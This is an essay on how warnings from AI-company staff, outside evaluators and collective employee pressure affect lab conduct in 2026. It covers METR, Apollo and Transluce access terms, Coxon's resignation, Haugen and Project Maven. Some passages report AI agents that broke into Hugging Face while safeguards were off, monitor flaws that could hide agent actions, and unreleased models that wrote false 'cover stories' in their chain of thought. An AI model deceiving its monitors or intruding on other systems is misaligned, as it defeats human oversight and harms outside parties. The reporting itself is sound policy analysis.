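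The most important term for staff may be an informal one. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. An Anthropic researcher who tells METR over lunch that a test was shortened is therefore doing what her employer has encouraged. But encouragement is weaker than a promise, and it leaves open whether METR must keep her name from her managers and what happens if she mentions something about the model's architecture by mistake. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

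The terms also had to be negotiated. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by the Indian Express, cited two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. The companies feared that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. One measure under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators work, which would make it difficult for staff to talk to them privately.

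That fear has some basis. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believed they had obtained nothing sensitive, but an organisation that collects secrets from several AI companies is an obvious target.

### Outside evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI had tried a smaller version in the summer. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI had them accompanied on site and their company devices never left the premises. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's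 actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

OpenAI received a 61-page report on the exercise, while the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood had agreed to let OpenAI redact sensitive information, and this time they could not independently disclose what it had redacted, so readers of the summary could not tell whether a detail was left out because it was a trade secret or because it was embarrassing. The two organisations said they expected more openness in future.

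The four agreements that OpenAI signed in November allow more openness about the limits, but they restrict conversations with staff. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has sent six people to OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses its right to explain publicly the conditions under which it works. But if an employee who is not on OpenAI's pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This makes Apollo nearly useless to most staff for confidential reports, because an employee who approached it about her managers would have to expect the company to find out.

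Publishing what she said would be difficult too. The terms quoted by thezvi let Apollo publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can also say that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The rule has some justification, since employees make mistakes and an evaluator should check what they say. But if her information is about an order a manager gave aloud, Apollo may be unable to establish it without OpenAI's help.

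Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

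Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a better way to escalate concerns. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit starting in early December, for which Transluce takes no payment. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can take disagreements directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted report. Transluce will publish a list of its access requests and whether OpenAI agreed to them. If an employee's warning prompts a request and OpenAI refuses it, the public could at least learn of the refusal.

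### Rules for what staff may tell evaluators

Evaluators can replace staff as a source only on questions they have permission to study. Thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. If an employee knows that managers broke the safety plan, none of the four teams is looking for that information. Evaluators also depend on the company for continued access, so one who takes up the employee's complaint risks losing the work. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, which removes one conflict of interest, but it still depends on the company for access.

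SB 53 does not protect what an employee tells an outside evaluator, so her position depends on her contract and on what her manager considers appropriate. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 showed how badly staff and the company can disagree afterwards about what was appropriate.

Companies could prevent much of this by writing the rules down before the evaluators arrive. The rules should state which subjects staff may discuss, confirm that doing so does not breach their confidentiality agreements, and name an approved messaging system. OpenAI wants records it can check later, and staff want to speak without their managers listening, so the system could keep every message but let only a committee of independent directors open them. The company could still investigate a real leak.

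The evaluator also needs instructions for handling a concern outside its assignment. It might pass the concern to the board without naming the employee who raised it, or tell her how to reach the attorney general. The company could still forbid staff to discuss model architecture, as Anthropic does with METR, and dismiss anyone who deliberately ignores the ban. But someone who accidentally reveals a forbidden detail should keep her job if she promptly reports the mistake.

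## How one person's warning leads to consequences

Clear rules about what staff may tell an evaluator make it safer to give a warning, but they don't oblige anyone to act on it. The open letter's argument depends on someone with power over the company then acting (premise 4).

An employee's warning has to go through six steps to have any effect. The employee has a concern, finds evidence for it and takes it to a recipient. The recipient then has to believe her and act, and the company has to change its conduct. The first three steps are largely up to the employee, but the last three depend on other people, some of whom may want her to be wrong.

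A warning caused a change that followed it only if the change would otherwise have come later, in a weaker form or not at all. This is especially hard to judge for the best-known warnings of 2026, because the July attack on Hugging Face had alarmed lawmakers before those warnings reached them.

### Warnings inside OpenAI before the breach

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees told top executives by email that the company was not adequately monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast to meet the release schedule. The New York Times reported the exchange on 29 September 2026, in a story that DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

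The Times saw the messages, so there is good evidence that the warning reached people with the power to act on it. The evidence that they did nothing is weaker, because it comes from the employees, who said that OpenAI added no security measures in response. Two employees also told the paper that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, and that the company dismissed them or acted too slowly. An OpenAI spokesman said the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them, but recognised "a need to move faster".

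The House Democrats' October letter to Sam Altman repeated the story, but it cited the Times, so it does not independently confirm what happened. Constantin reports that, according to the lawmakers, OpenAI's August reply to Congressman Greg Casar did not mention the employees' warnings. Casar did not know the emails existed, so he could not have asked about them.

The two employees were right that monitoring was a weakness. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the models in the July test ran without the systems that automatically review and block risky activity. OpenAI had deliberately switched off its usual safeguards to see how far the models could go, and relied on the test environment to contain them. Better monitoring might have caught the agents earlier, though nobody can be sure it would have stopped them. The employees' warning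 about weak monitoring was also much less specific than a prediction that agents would break into another company.

The executives seem to have believed the employees' warning but not acted on it. Nothing in the Times story indicates that they thought the employees were mistaken. They thought the release date mattered more, and they were responsible for meeting it.

Outsiders who reported security flaws to OpenAI had similar trouble. In July, the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI it had found a way into the company's systems. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised and the company paid them $6,500. In September, a nonprofit called the Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats on a compromised device. The report stalled in OpenAI's official programme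 until one of the foundation's analysts, Patrick Wardle, wrote directly to Stuckey and to friends at the company, contacts that most people with a warning don't have.

By late September, staff warnings seemed to carry more weight. On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns raised by its own researchers. If that explanation is accurate, all six links held at the same company that had put its schedule first a few months earlier. The Times story cannot have caused the announcement, because it was published a day later. But by then OpenAI had accidentally attacked another company, had paused the training of its most advanced models and was facing questions from Congress. The researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra therefore had more to point to than their colleagues in the spring, who could only say that something might go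 wrong.

### Frances Haugen and Facebook

Frances Haugen was a product manager at Facebook, where she worked on election misinformation and similar problems. Before she left in May 2021, she copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. She gave them to the Wall Street Journal, which began publishing articles based on them that September. Her lawyers also filed SEC complaints alleging that Facebook had misled its investors. She revealed her identity on television on 3 October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later.

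Haugen's best-known document was a slide from Facebook's own research. According to the slide, Instagram, which Facebook owns, made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that for 11 of the 12 difficulties in the survey, girls who struggled with them were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt. That is a substantial objection to how the research was interpreted, but nobody had to rely on Haugen's word that the research existed, and Facebook could not deny it.

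On 27 September 2021, two weeks after the Journal's article about teenagers, Facebook paused its work on a version of Instagram for children under 13. The articles added to pressure from the attorneys general of 44 states and territories, who had asked Facebook in May to drop the project. Facebook had resisted that request for four months before the article appeared.

The legal effects took much longer. In November 2021 a group of state attorneys general opened an investigation and cited reports about Facebook's internal research, so it is reasonable to give Haugen part of the credit for the investigation. In October 2023, 33 states sued the company, by then renamed Meta, in federal court. The case for crediting her with Europe's new rules is weaker. The European Commission had proposed its Digital Services Act in December 2020, and Britain had published a draft of its online safety law in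 May 2021, months before she went public. Her testimony may still have made these laws stricter.

Other recipients did little. The SEC does not appear to have brought a case based on Haugen's complaints. Congress held hearings but passed no general law on children's online safety in the next three years. The New York Times reported in October 2021 that Facebook had restricted access to some internal discussions about safety. Haugen was able to collect so much because thousands of employees could read these discussions, so the next person with a similar concern would probably find less.

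In 2026, Anthropic's draft of a federal AI law leaked, and critics attacked the clauses that would have overridden state laws. Wiblin reports that the company quickly said it would rewrite them to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, though apparently not halt a model themselves. The leaker may not have been an employee. But because anyone could read the text and object to a particular clause, Anthropic could not dismiss the complaints as a former employee's misunderstanding.

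### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

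Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he first took his concerns to his managers at Anthropic and considered moving to a safety job there, but decided that even that job would make him "complicit in the race". According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he at first meant only to leave, then concluded that the resignation itself could be useful.

Coxon claimed that AI developers privately fear extinction and that AI could cause it within a few years. His colleagues could confirm the first claim. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making models do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, though he thought the risk from present models was low. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more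 worried. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes both replies. The second claim is a forecast, and colleagues' worry can't establish it, however many of them share it.

Coxon also gave investigators very little to examine. In an interview summarised in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that it would have to as the pressure grew. He therefore identified no past decision whose records a regulator could demand.

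*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within days. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. But the Republican leaders who controlled the House showed no sign of treating the matter as urgent, and the House was scheduled to work only four more days before the election. Some Democrats were unconvinced too. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

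The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to back the same bill, which had not happened in years of hearings. The timing alone doesn't show that he was responsible. The senators had also just spent a summer reading about AI agents that broke into other companies, and in late August more than 100 technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed an open letter calling for better preparation for superintelligence. Coxon may have brought the senators together, or he may have given them a good occasion to do what they were already inclined to do.

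Coxon more clearly helped to shape the New York City Council's hearing on 5 October. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked him to testify while she was promoting a package of AI bills. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent representatives after her office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. SpaceX's AI unit did not appear, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce a subpoena against it. But the July attack could also explain the hearing. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* begins its account of what made lawmakers anxious with the Hugging Face disclosure.

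The hearing made the companies answer questions in public, which is the middle step in Bovens's definition of accountability. Menin asked the executives for a numerical estimate of the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer, who runs policy development at OpenAI, said she did not know, and that a 1% chance of catastrophe would be as unacceptable as a 20% chance. When the council asked about the three safety researchers OpenAI had just dismissed, she said she had not been involved in the decision. A company can send someone who does not know the answers, and a city council can do little about it.

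The lawmakers also wanted different remedies from Coxon's. On television in September he had suggested that Congress let the companies regulate themselves while it worked out a longer-term framework, because he believed the companies' leaders wanted to slow down (Mint's *‘They want to slow down’*). Menin said that self-regulation was "not going to work". She was considering a kill switch for rogue AI systems. Coxon told the council that this might help in the short term but would not be enough. Once a warning is public, people with power decide how to respond, and they may use it to support a measure that the person who gave the warning thinks is inadequate.

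It is hard to say whether he changed any company's conduct. Four days after his posts, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced models. But Anthropic had already said before the resignation that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed", and a careful essay on company strategy usually takes longer than four days to write. By early December, Congress had passed none of the laws its members had proposed in September. Many Democrats said in September that they would act in 2027 if they won a majority, and they have since won one, so it is too early to say that his warning failed.

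### The sources behind the November report

On 24 November Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen anonymous sources who were at or close to the two companies and familiar with their internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the most capable unreleased models. In internal tests these models had become difficult or impossible to control. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" in the chain of thought that researchers read to monitor them.

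This goes well beyond what Coxon had said, because it concerns existing models and observed behaviour. But outsiders cannot test an unreleased model, so readers have to decide how much to trust the sources.

The count of more than two dozen sources is less informative than it looks. "Sources familiar with the internal debates" are not necessarily employees, and Mills quotes some people from outside the two companies. If only three of 25 people saw a model deceive its monitors and the other 22 heard about it from them, the evidence is about as strong as having three witnesses, not 25. The sources also disagreed about what to do. Some thought the control problems were fixable, others wanted the companies to stop training new models, and there was a debate about whether to keep the best models for internal use only.

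Neither company denied the central claim. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Both companies had already made these decisions, so the article did not cause them. But the replies make the sources more believable, because companies that saw no problem would have had little reason to delay anything.

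Politicians readily believed the report, at least in public. Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the next year to act, according to International Business Times' *Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time that morning, in premarket trading. That trading begins at 4 a.m. in New York and Axios published at 5:45, so the fall may have started before the article appeared.

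Anonymity protected the sources but made the later steps toward consequences harder. Casar will find it hard to hear from people whose names he does not know. A committee can subpoena a named employee and question her under oath, but it would first have to identify an anonymous one, and searching for the sources would frighten the people it wants to hear from.

The table compares the four cases.

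| | Evidence | Recipient | Belief | Action | Changed conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two OpenAI employees | What they saw of the company's testing | Their own executives | Executives did not dispute the concern, as far as we know | None, according to the employees | None before the breach |
| Haugen | The company's internal research | The press, the SEC and Congress | Widespread, though Facebook disputed what the research meant | Hearings, a state investigation and a lawsuit by 33 states | Facebook paused Instagram for children |
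| Coxon | His account of what colleagues feared | The public | Colleagues confirmed their fears; lawmakers were divided about the forecast | Proposed bills and a city hearing | None that one can clearly trace to him |
| Axios's sources | More than two dozen anonymous accounts | A reporter | Neither company denied it | Calls for oversight | None known by early December |

The OpenAI employees went to the recipients who could have acted fastest, but achieved the least. Haugen's recipients were much slower, but they were independent of Facebook and she gave them documents. Coxon reached the largest audience of the four with the least evidence, and his warning led mostly to talk. These cases give some reason to think that documents and an independent recipient matter more than audience size, though four cases chosen for their fame can't establish a rule.

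### What studies of warnings have found

The accounting researchers Andrew Call, Gerald Martin, Nathan Sharp and Jaron Wilde tested whether whistleblowers make a difference once a case reaches the authorities. For *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018), they obtained records of employees' whistleblowing complaints from the US government, matched them against the full set of federal enforcement actions against companies for misstating their finances, and compared the cases with and without a whistleblower.

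Cases with a whistleblower ended in larger fines for the company and its employees and in longer prison sentences for executives. Regulators also started proceedings sooner. An earlier version of the paper put the differences at about $93 million for the company, $57 million for employees and 27 months in prison. These are averages, and a few enormous frauds account for much of the money, so a typical whistleblower probably added far less.

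One difficulty is that employees may be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would bring heavier penalties anyway. The researchers allowed for the differences between cases that they could measure, but the data may not capture how brazen a fraud was. The study also includes only cases in which the government took action, so it cannot show how many complaints officials ignored. And the officials in these cases had a clear law and long experience of enforcing it, which an AI regulator that receives a report of a deceptive model does not yet have.

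*It's about Power* (2023) covers the earlier steps in this process. David Gray Widder, Derrick Zhen, Laura Dabbish and James Herbsleb surveyed 115 people who work on software and interviewed 21, across five continents. They let people name their own ethical concerns rather than offering a list. These ranged from simple bugs to doubts about whether an industry should exist. Common subjects included military uses, surveillance, privacy and advertising.

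The researchers found that these people had little difficulty recognising a problem but much more difficulty getting anyone to resolve it. Some feared for their income or immigration status, and others had managers whose incentives conflicted with fixing the problem. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not change the outcome. Widder and his colleagues conclude that helping staff gain the power to resolve ethical problems, particularly as a group, is more useful than training them to spot such problems. The two OpenAI employees closely fit this description, since they had spotted the problem and told the right people.

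The survey of 115 volunteers cannot show what share of all warnings fail. People with strong ethical concerns, especially unresolved ones, were probably more willing to take part, and the researchers heard only the engineers' side. Some concerns may have gone nowhere because a manager had a good answer to them. No one seems to have counted how many warnings at AI companies succeeded, either. Wiblin calls the record of staff and public pressure on these companies "pretty remarkable" for the modest effort behind it, but he advocates more such pressure, and his list would leave out failures that drew no attention.

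### Leaving as a way of being believed

Someone who gives up money to deliver a warning is easier to believe. Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem more powerful, and an employee with shares might gain from that. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, so he had no stake in Anthropic's valuation. He still held shares in OpenAI, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat*, but he had criticised OpenAI just as harshly.

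Suppose a listener thinks a researcher is equally likely to be sincere or exaggerating for effect. A sincere researcher would give up her shares to speak 20% of the time, and an exaggerating one only 2% of the time. If she gives them up, the chance that she is sincere rises from 50% to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02) ≈ 91%. But the listener has learned nothing about whether she is right, because people can sacrifice a fortune for a mistaken belief. Coxon's critic in Congress doubted his judgement rather than his honesty.

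When an employee resigns, the people who relied on her information also lose out. Once she leaves, she learns nothing new about the company's models, and the leading models change every few months. When Coxon testified in October, he could only describe Anthropic as it was in early September. Within days of his announcement, two other safety researchers, Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google, also resigned. Their departures, like those from OpenAI in 2024, left fewer people inside the companies to object.

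Haugen reduced this loss by collecting evidence before she left, though her documents also became dated, and most AI staff would break their confidentiality agreements by copying as much as she did. Hubinger and Marks instead kept their jobs, access and influence, and publicly confirmed what a colleague had said. They sacrificed less by speaking than Coxon did, but they still admitted something awkward about their employer under their own names. Coxon's resignation drew the attention, and confirmation from people still inside then made it much harder to dismiss him as a disgruntled newcomer.

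Resignation is probably most useful when the employee has tried the internal routes, has nothing more to learn that would help anyone, and knows colleagues who will stay and can confirm what she says. It is least useful when she is one of the few people who understand a particular danger. In that case, a regulator might well prefer that she stay at the company.

### When many people can each disclose alone

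The problem so far has been that good warnings achieve too little, but an individual's disclosure can also do harm, for example by teaching attackers how to misuse a model. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a reason to expect too many harmful disclosures, even from well-meaning people. They call it the unilateralist's curse.

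The unilateralist's curse arises when several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each takes it if she thinks it would do more good than harm. Everyone's estimate contains some error. If the step is harmful, most of them will judge it correctly and hold back, but the step is taken if even one person goes ahead. That person will be the one who most overrates the benefit, and the biggest error is likely to be larger in a larger group.

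Suppose ten researchers know exactly how an unreleased model found a way into a power grid's control systems. Publishing the details would put pressure on the company, but would help attackers more. Call the true value of publication −1, and let each researcher's estimate miss the truth by a random amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each then has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that publication would do good. The chance that at least one of the ten publishes is:

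1 − 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 82%

Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that people in this position talk to one another and pool their estimates. If they can't, each should treat the others' inaction as evidence against acting. A researcher who finds that nine equally informed colleagues have chosen not to publish should suspect that she is the one who is mistaken.

This advice needs care at AI companies, because the nine may agree with her but stay silent for fear of losing their jobs and shares. Their silence would then reflect how the company treats critics, and would not be evidence about the merits of disclosure. She can find out only by asking them, which is harder if the company investigates staff for talking to one another.

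Fear protects the public from the curse, but it has a serious drawback. The table compares three situations for the same ten researchers and adds a case in which publication would do good, with a true value of +1.

| How the ten researchers decide | Chance that someone makes the harmful disclosure | Chance that someone makes the useful one |
|---|---|---|
| Each publishes whenever she thinks it would do good | 82% | Almost 100% |
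| The same, but fear stops nine in ten of those who want to publish | 15% | 58% |
| No fear, but each publishes only if she estimates the benefit at more than 1.12 | 16% | 99.8% |

Fear and a higher standard of judgement prevent about the same number of harmful disclosures, but fear also suppresses two in five useful ones. The higher standard suppresses hardly any, because when a disclosure has a real benefit, at least one of the ten people judging it will almost certainly see that the benefit is large. These figures assume that the researchers make their mistakes independently. If they all read the same alarming memo, they will err in the same direction and a higher standard will work less well. Even so, the curse is a poor argument for letting companies intimidate their staff.

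An employee can also limit the risks of disclosure by doing it in stages. She starts with the smallest group that can check her claim and act on it, tells them only what they need, and goes further only if they fail to do so. For the power-grid flaw, she might begin with the board's safety committee and give it a deadline to reply. She could then take the details to the state attorney general and tell a member of Congress in general terms that the danger exists. If it came to that, she could tell the public that the model had failed a test, but not how. At each stage, someone new can find any error in her estimate before the information has spread too far to recall. The open letter's fourth principle and the European whistleblower directive both work roughly like this.

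Staged disclosure does not entirely remove the unilateralist's curse. If a regulator and four newspapers turn an employee down and a fifth newspaper publishes, the most credulous recipient has made the decision. She should treat each well-informed refusal as a reason to reconsider, unless the person who refused had something to lose by agreeing.

Staged disclosure fails more seriously when the first recipient is the source of the problem. The two OpenAI employees began with their executives, as staged disclosure recommends, but the executives had a release date to meet. A company that receives an internal report also learns that an employee is worried, and it can restrict her access before she reaches the next stage. The next recipient may also lack the power she needs, since even a state attorney general would need a court order to halt a training run.

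Reporting can also be too slow. OpenAI's agents did much of their work inside Hugging Face's systems within 13 hours, according to Metz and Stone, while the European directive normally gives an authority three months to respond before an employee may go public. An employee who sees an attack under way cannot sensibly wait for a committee's reply. For slower dangers, she can avoid endless delay by deciding at the start how long to give each recipient, before she has a reason to talk herself into waiting longer.

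Staged disclosure is of little use for a warning like Coxon's. He revealed no dangerous details, so the public lost little if he was wrong, and no committee or regulator was responsible for deciding whether the whole industry was moving too fast.

The unilateralist's curse also applies to AI companies. Several of them can train or release a dangerous model without the others' agreement, and the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to go first. If its staff defer to their managers because they distrust their own judgement, they leave the decision to the people who are probably most wrong about the danger.

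## Collective pressure by staff and whose interests it serves

A company can usually replace one engineer who refuses to work on a project, but it cannot easily replace 200. When staff act together, managers may give in to keep them, even if they aren't persuaded that the staff are right. Whether this pressure is good for the public depends on what the staff ask for.

### Why a threat to leave can work

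In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) borrows from labour economics a definition of bargaining power as the ability to impose costs on the other side for failing to agree, while avoiding or absorbing one's own. AI staff can impose costs by leaving, refusing particular work or putting off people the company wants to hire. They can often absorb their own costs because another company would gladly employ them. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2019 that "there aren't enough researchers to go around" and that individual researchers therefore have a lot of power.

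Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition in 2025 pushed pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people. Wiblin adds that companies are afraid their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would also hurt recruitment.

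A rough calculation shows when a threat should succeed. Let *n* be the number of people who threaten to leave, *q* the share who would really go, *r* the cost to the company of each departure, and *C* the cost of granting the demand. A company that thinks only of its own interests gives way when:

*n* × *q* × *r* > *C*

If 200 researchers threaten to leave, 10% of them mean it, and each departure costs the company $5 million in recruitment and delayed work, the company's expected loss is 200 × 0.1 × $5 million = $100 million. To avoid that loss, it would give up a contract that earns it $9 million, but not a model release that it expects to earn $1 billion. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) quotes a shorter version of this rule from the labour organiser Jane McAlevey: "High concession costs require high power."

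Scarcity matters because it raises *r*. A few workers in critical positions can exert more pressure than a larger group elsewhere. McAlevey studied a union drive at a pork factory where the workers who unloaded the pigs could stop the whole production line by themselves. At an AI company, the equivalent might be the small team that keeps a large training run going.

Having more signatories raises *n*, and agreement among them raises *q*. Managers have to guess how many signatories would leave, and they will guess low if the signatories disagree or have made the same threat before and stayed. Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought harmful, compared with 5% of all technology workers. That rate is high enough to make a threat to leave believable, though people may have had several reasons for leaving.

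It also helps if staff ask for something specific, such as cancelling a contract. A company can do that in a day, and everyone can see whether it has. If staff ask it to "take safety seriously", it can set up a committee and say the matter is closed.

A threat by staff to leave is more credible when a rival company wants to hire them. But if a rival would also take over the work they object to, the staff can win the dispute without changing anything for the public.

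Automation of AI research could weaken all of this. If AI systems did most of the routine work and each departure therefore cost the company $500,000 rather than $5 million, the same 200 researchers could threaten only $10 million of damage. If the company also needed just 50 of them, the figure would fall to $2.5 million. Belfield raised a milder version of this problem in 2020, writing that staff might lose bargaining power if companies moved from research to implementation, which requires less skill.

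Staff leverage may not decline steadily. The last few people who understand how to supervise an automated research system could be extremely hard to replace, at least for a while, but a group that small is also easier to buy off. Staff who expect to lose their leverage would do well to use it now to win checks that will outlast it, such as a law or an outside auditor's right of access, instead of counting on threatening a walkout later.

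### Project Maven

The best-known success is the campaign by Google staff against Project Maven in 2018. Google had a $9 million contract with the US Department of Defense to build computer vision for drones. Many people saw it as a trial run for JEDI, a cloud computing contract worth $10 billion. Staff petitioned the company to cancel Maven and to promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build technology for war. Belfield counts 3,000 signatures in April, and Boag and colleagues report an eventual total of 4,000.

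Executives talked with some of the people who wrote the petition, but this didn't calm people down. Nine influential engineers then refused to build an "air gap" that Google needed to compete for secure contracts. It would have physically separated government data from other machines. In June Google said it would not renew Maven, and a week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In October it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI.

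Boag and colleagues cite reporting that the air gap was not very difficult to build, so Google could have found others to replace the nine engineers. But it apparently did not want to alienate engineers whom their coworkers respected. The contract itself was small, so *C* was low if one ignores the later business it might have led to.

Google had defended Maven as non-offensive work that flagged images for people to review. It never promised to avoid military work altogether, and said in 2018 that it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The Pentagon continued Maven, and Palantir, a data company with no qualms about such work, took over part of it.

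In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles, less than seven years after staff had won it. Hassabis and a colleague explained that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Companies keep such promises only while they are under pressure to do so, and *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) cites some evidence that staff at large AI companies have resisted military work less in recent years.

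### The Pentagon letters of 2026

Staff resistance revived in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to cut off Anthropic for refusing to let it use the company's models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. Staff at Google and OpenAI feared that their employers would accept the terms Anthropic had rejected. In an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, they asked their leaders to refuse as well. By 27 February more than 300 people at Google and more than 60 at OpenAI had signed.

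The Maven victory achieved little because the customer could take the work to another company. The letter tried to solve that problem, since the customer would have nowhere else to go if every company capable of the work refused it. Belfield describes military AI as having three players, the government, management and staff, each of whom can block a change. But staff at one company can block it only if no other company will do the work.

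The attempt failed within hours. That same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said its contract contained the same two limits, but critics replied that the wording left loopholes. A few days later, Altman conceded that the company had rushed, and OpenAI added stronger language on domestic surveillance. Staff may have helped bring about that revision, but customers were also protesting loudly, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed.

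According to press reports in April, more than 600 Google employees then asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work, but Google signed an agreement for such work. At Anthropic, staff pressure opposed the government's. Curi reports that researchers there made it harder for the company to reach a deal with the Pentagon after the clash.

### *Pacing the Frontier*

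On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,200 soon afterwards. They wrote that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the systems. No company or country wants to slow down alone, so the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

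The letter asks only for the ability to slow down, though some reports described it as a call to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi argues that this narrow wording won it so much support. People could sign without believing it was time to slow down or endorsing any particular view of the danger.

The signatories disagreed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. The 1,200 signatures are good evidence that many staff want the option to slow down, but much weaker evidence of how many would support using it.

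*Pacing the Frontier* also barely challenged the companies' leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Nobody threatened to leave, and the demand was addressed to the government, so the companies could agree while giving up almost nothing. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that OpenAI hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, that Anthropic was "glad to see broad agreement", and that Meta declined to comment.

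The letter may still have strengthened staff for later disputes. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at another laboratory, said he signed because it helped to establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. An engineer who privately worries about automated research can now see that over a thousand colleagues, including some of her bosses, have publicly said something similar, so she has reason to expect support if she later asks her own company to delay a training run.

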